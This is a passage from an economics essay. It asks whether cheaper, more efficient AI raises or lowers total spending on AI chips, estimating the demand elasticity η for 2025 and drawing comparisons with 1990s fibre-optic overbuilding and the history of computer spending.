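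Investors who expected an immediate fall in chip orders were wrong, but DeepSeek's efficiency may not have caused the increase. Meta announced its figure before Nvidia's shares fell, and data centres take so long to plan that the figure can hardly have been a response to R1. *Photons = Tokens* attributes an explosion of demand to cheaper models, but models also became much more capable in 2025, particularly at writing software, and would have attracted more users at the old prices. DeepSeek itself wanted more hardware. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was getting advanced chips, not money.

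### Why rising spending doesn't settle the question

Epoch AI argues that spending on AI computing has risen more than a thousandfold while methods have become more efficient. This rules out the claim that efficiency always reduces spending. It can't show that η is above 1, because spending also rises when people want more AI at any given price.

The estimate of η for 2025 depends strongly on how much spending would have grown at unchanged prices. Spending on AI chips rose by 63 per cent that year, and their performance per dollar rose by 91 per cent. If software also became three times as efficient, a dollar bought 5.7 times as much AI as the year before. If nothing else affected spending, η was about 1.28. But if better models, new uses and investors' money would have doubled spending at unchanged prices, η was only 0.88, and the efficiency gains held spending down. If they would have tripled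 it, η was 0.65.

Some of the spending in 2025 also paid for data centres that companies expected to need later, so the total reflects forecasts as well as current use. To separate these causes, economists would need to find lasting price changes unrelated to demand and track total use for years afterwards.

Use of a technology can also grow quickly while the companies that supply it lose money. *Jevons or DWDM?*, by divergentcompute, compares AI with the telephone networks of the late 1990s. DWDM sends many signals through one optical fibre at once, each in a different colour of light, which multiplied the capacity of cables already in the ground. Internet traffic kept growing throughout the crash that followed, but capacity grew faster than revenue, and the networks' owners couldn't pay their debts. The investment loop depends on revenue, so even enormous growth in tokens would not sustain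 it if η were below 1 and new uses came too slowly.

### When η might fall

Efficiency gains can't easily reduce chip sales at the moment, because buyers want more computing than they can get. In July 2026 Amazon's chief executive said that the company's planned spending for the year would still leave it short of capacity, according to a report cited in Tunguz's *There's not enough AI*. If customers want twice as much computing as suppliers can provide, software that halves the computing they need only brings demand down to supply, but a second gain of the same size could leave chips idle.

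Spending limits such as Uber's have a similar effect within a company. If employees always spend the full $1,500, halving the price doubles their use and leaves the bill unchanged, so their η is exactly 1. It drops below 1 once they run out of useful ways to spend the full amount.

η also tends to fall as a service gets cheap, because people meet their most obvious needs first. In one of Hull and Sattath's examples, demand for computing follows a straight line, and η is 3 at the starting price. On that line it falls to 1 after a price cut of a third and to 0.6 after a cut of a half. Early price cuts would then raise hardware demand, and later ones would reduce it, although nothing about the customers had changed.

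Epoch AI notes that American spending on computers grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1 per cent of GDP in 2000, while prices fell enormously. That share then declined even though prices kept falling. Epoch AI suggests that this happened because consumer markets had become saturated. Spending on AI could also fall as a share of GDP once nearly everyone has a model good enough for routine tasks.

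Epoch AI nevertheless expects spending on AI to keep rising, because AI could do work that people are now paid for. American wages and benefits come to about 60 per cent of GDP, roughly a hundred times what the country spent on computing hardware in early 2025. Each gain in efficiency opens another market if it lets a model take over jobs that the previous one couldn't do at any price a business would pay. That depends on models becoming capable enough, and if their abilities levelled off, η would probably fall as demand for existing uses was met.

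Users would lose less than chipmakers if that happened. Software improves threefold a year and chips by 49 per cent, so a dollar buys about 4.5 times as much AI each year. If chips stopped improving, it would still buy three times as much each year for as long as the software gains lasted. Those gains might not last long if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the largest ones in training have depended on developers using ever more computing power.
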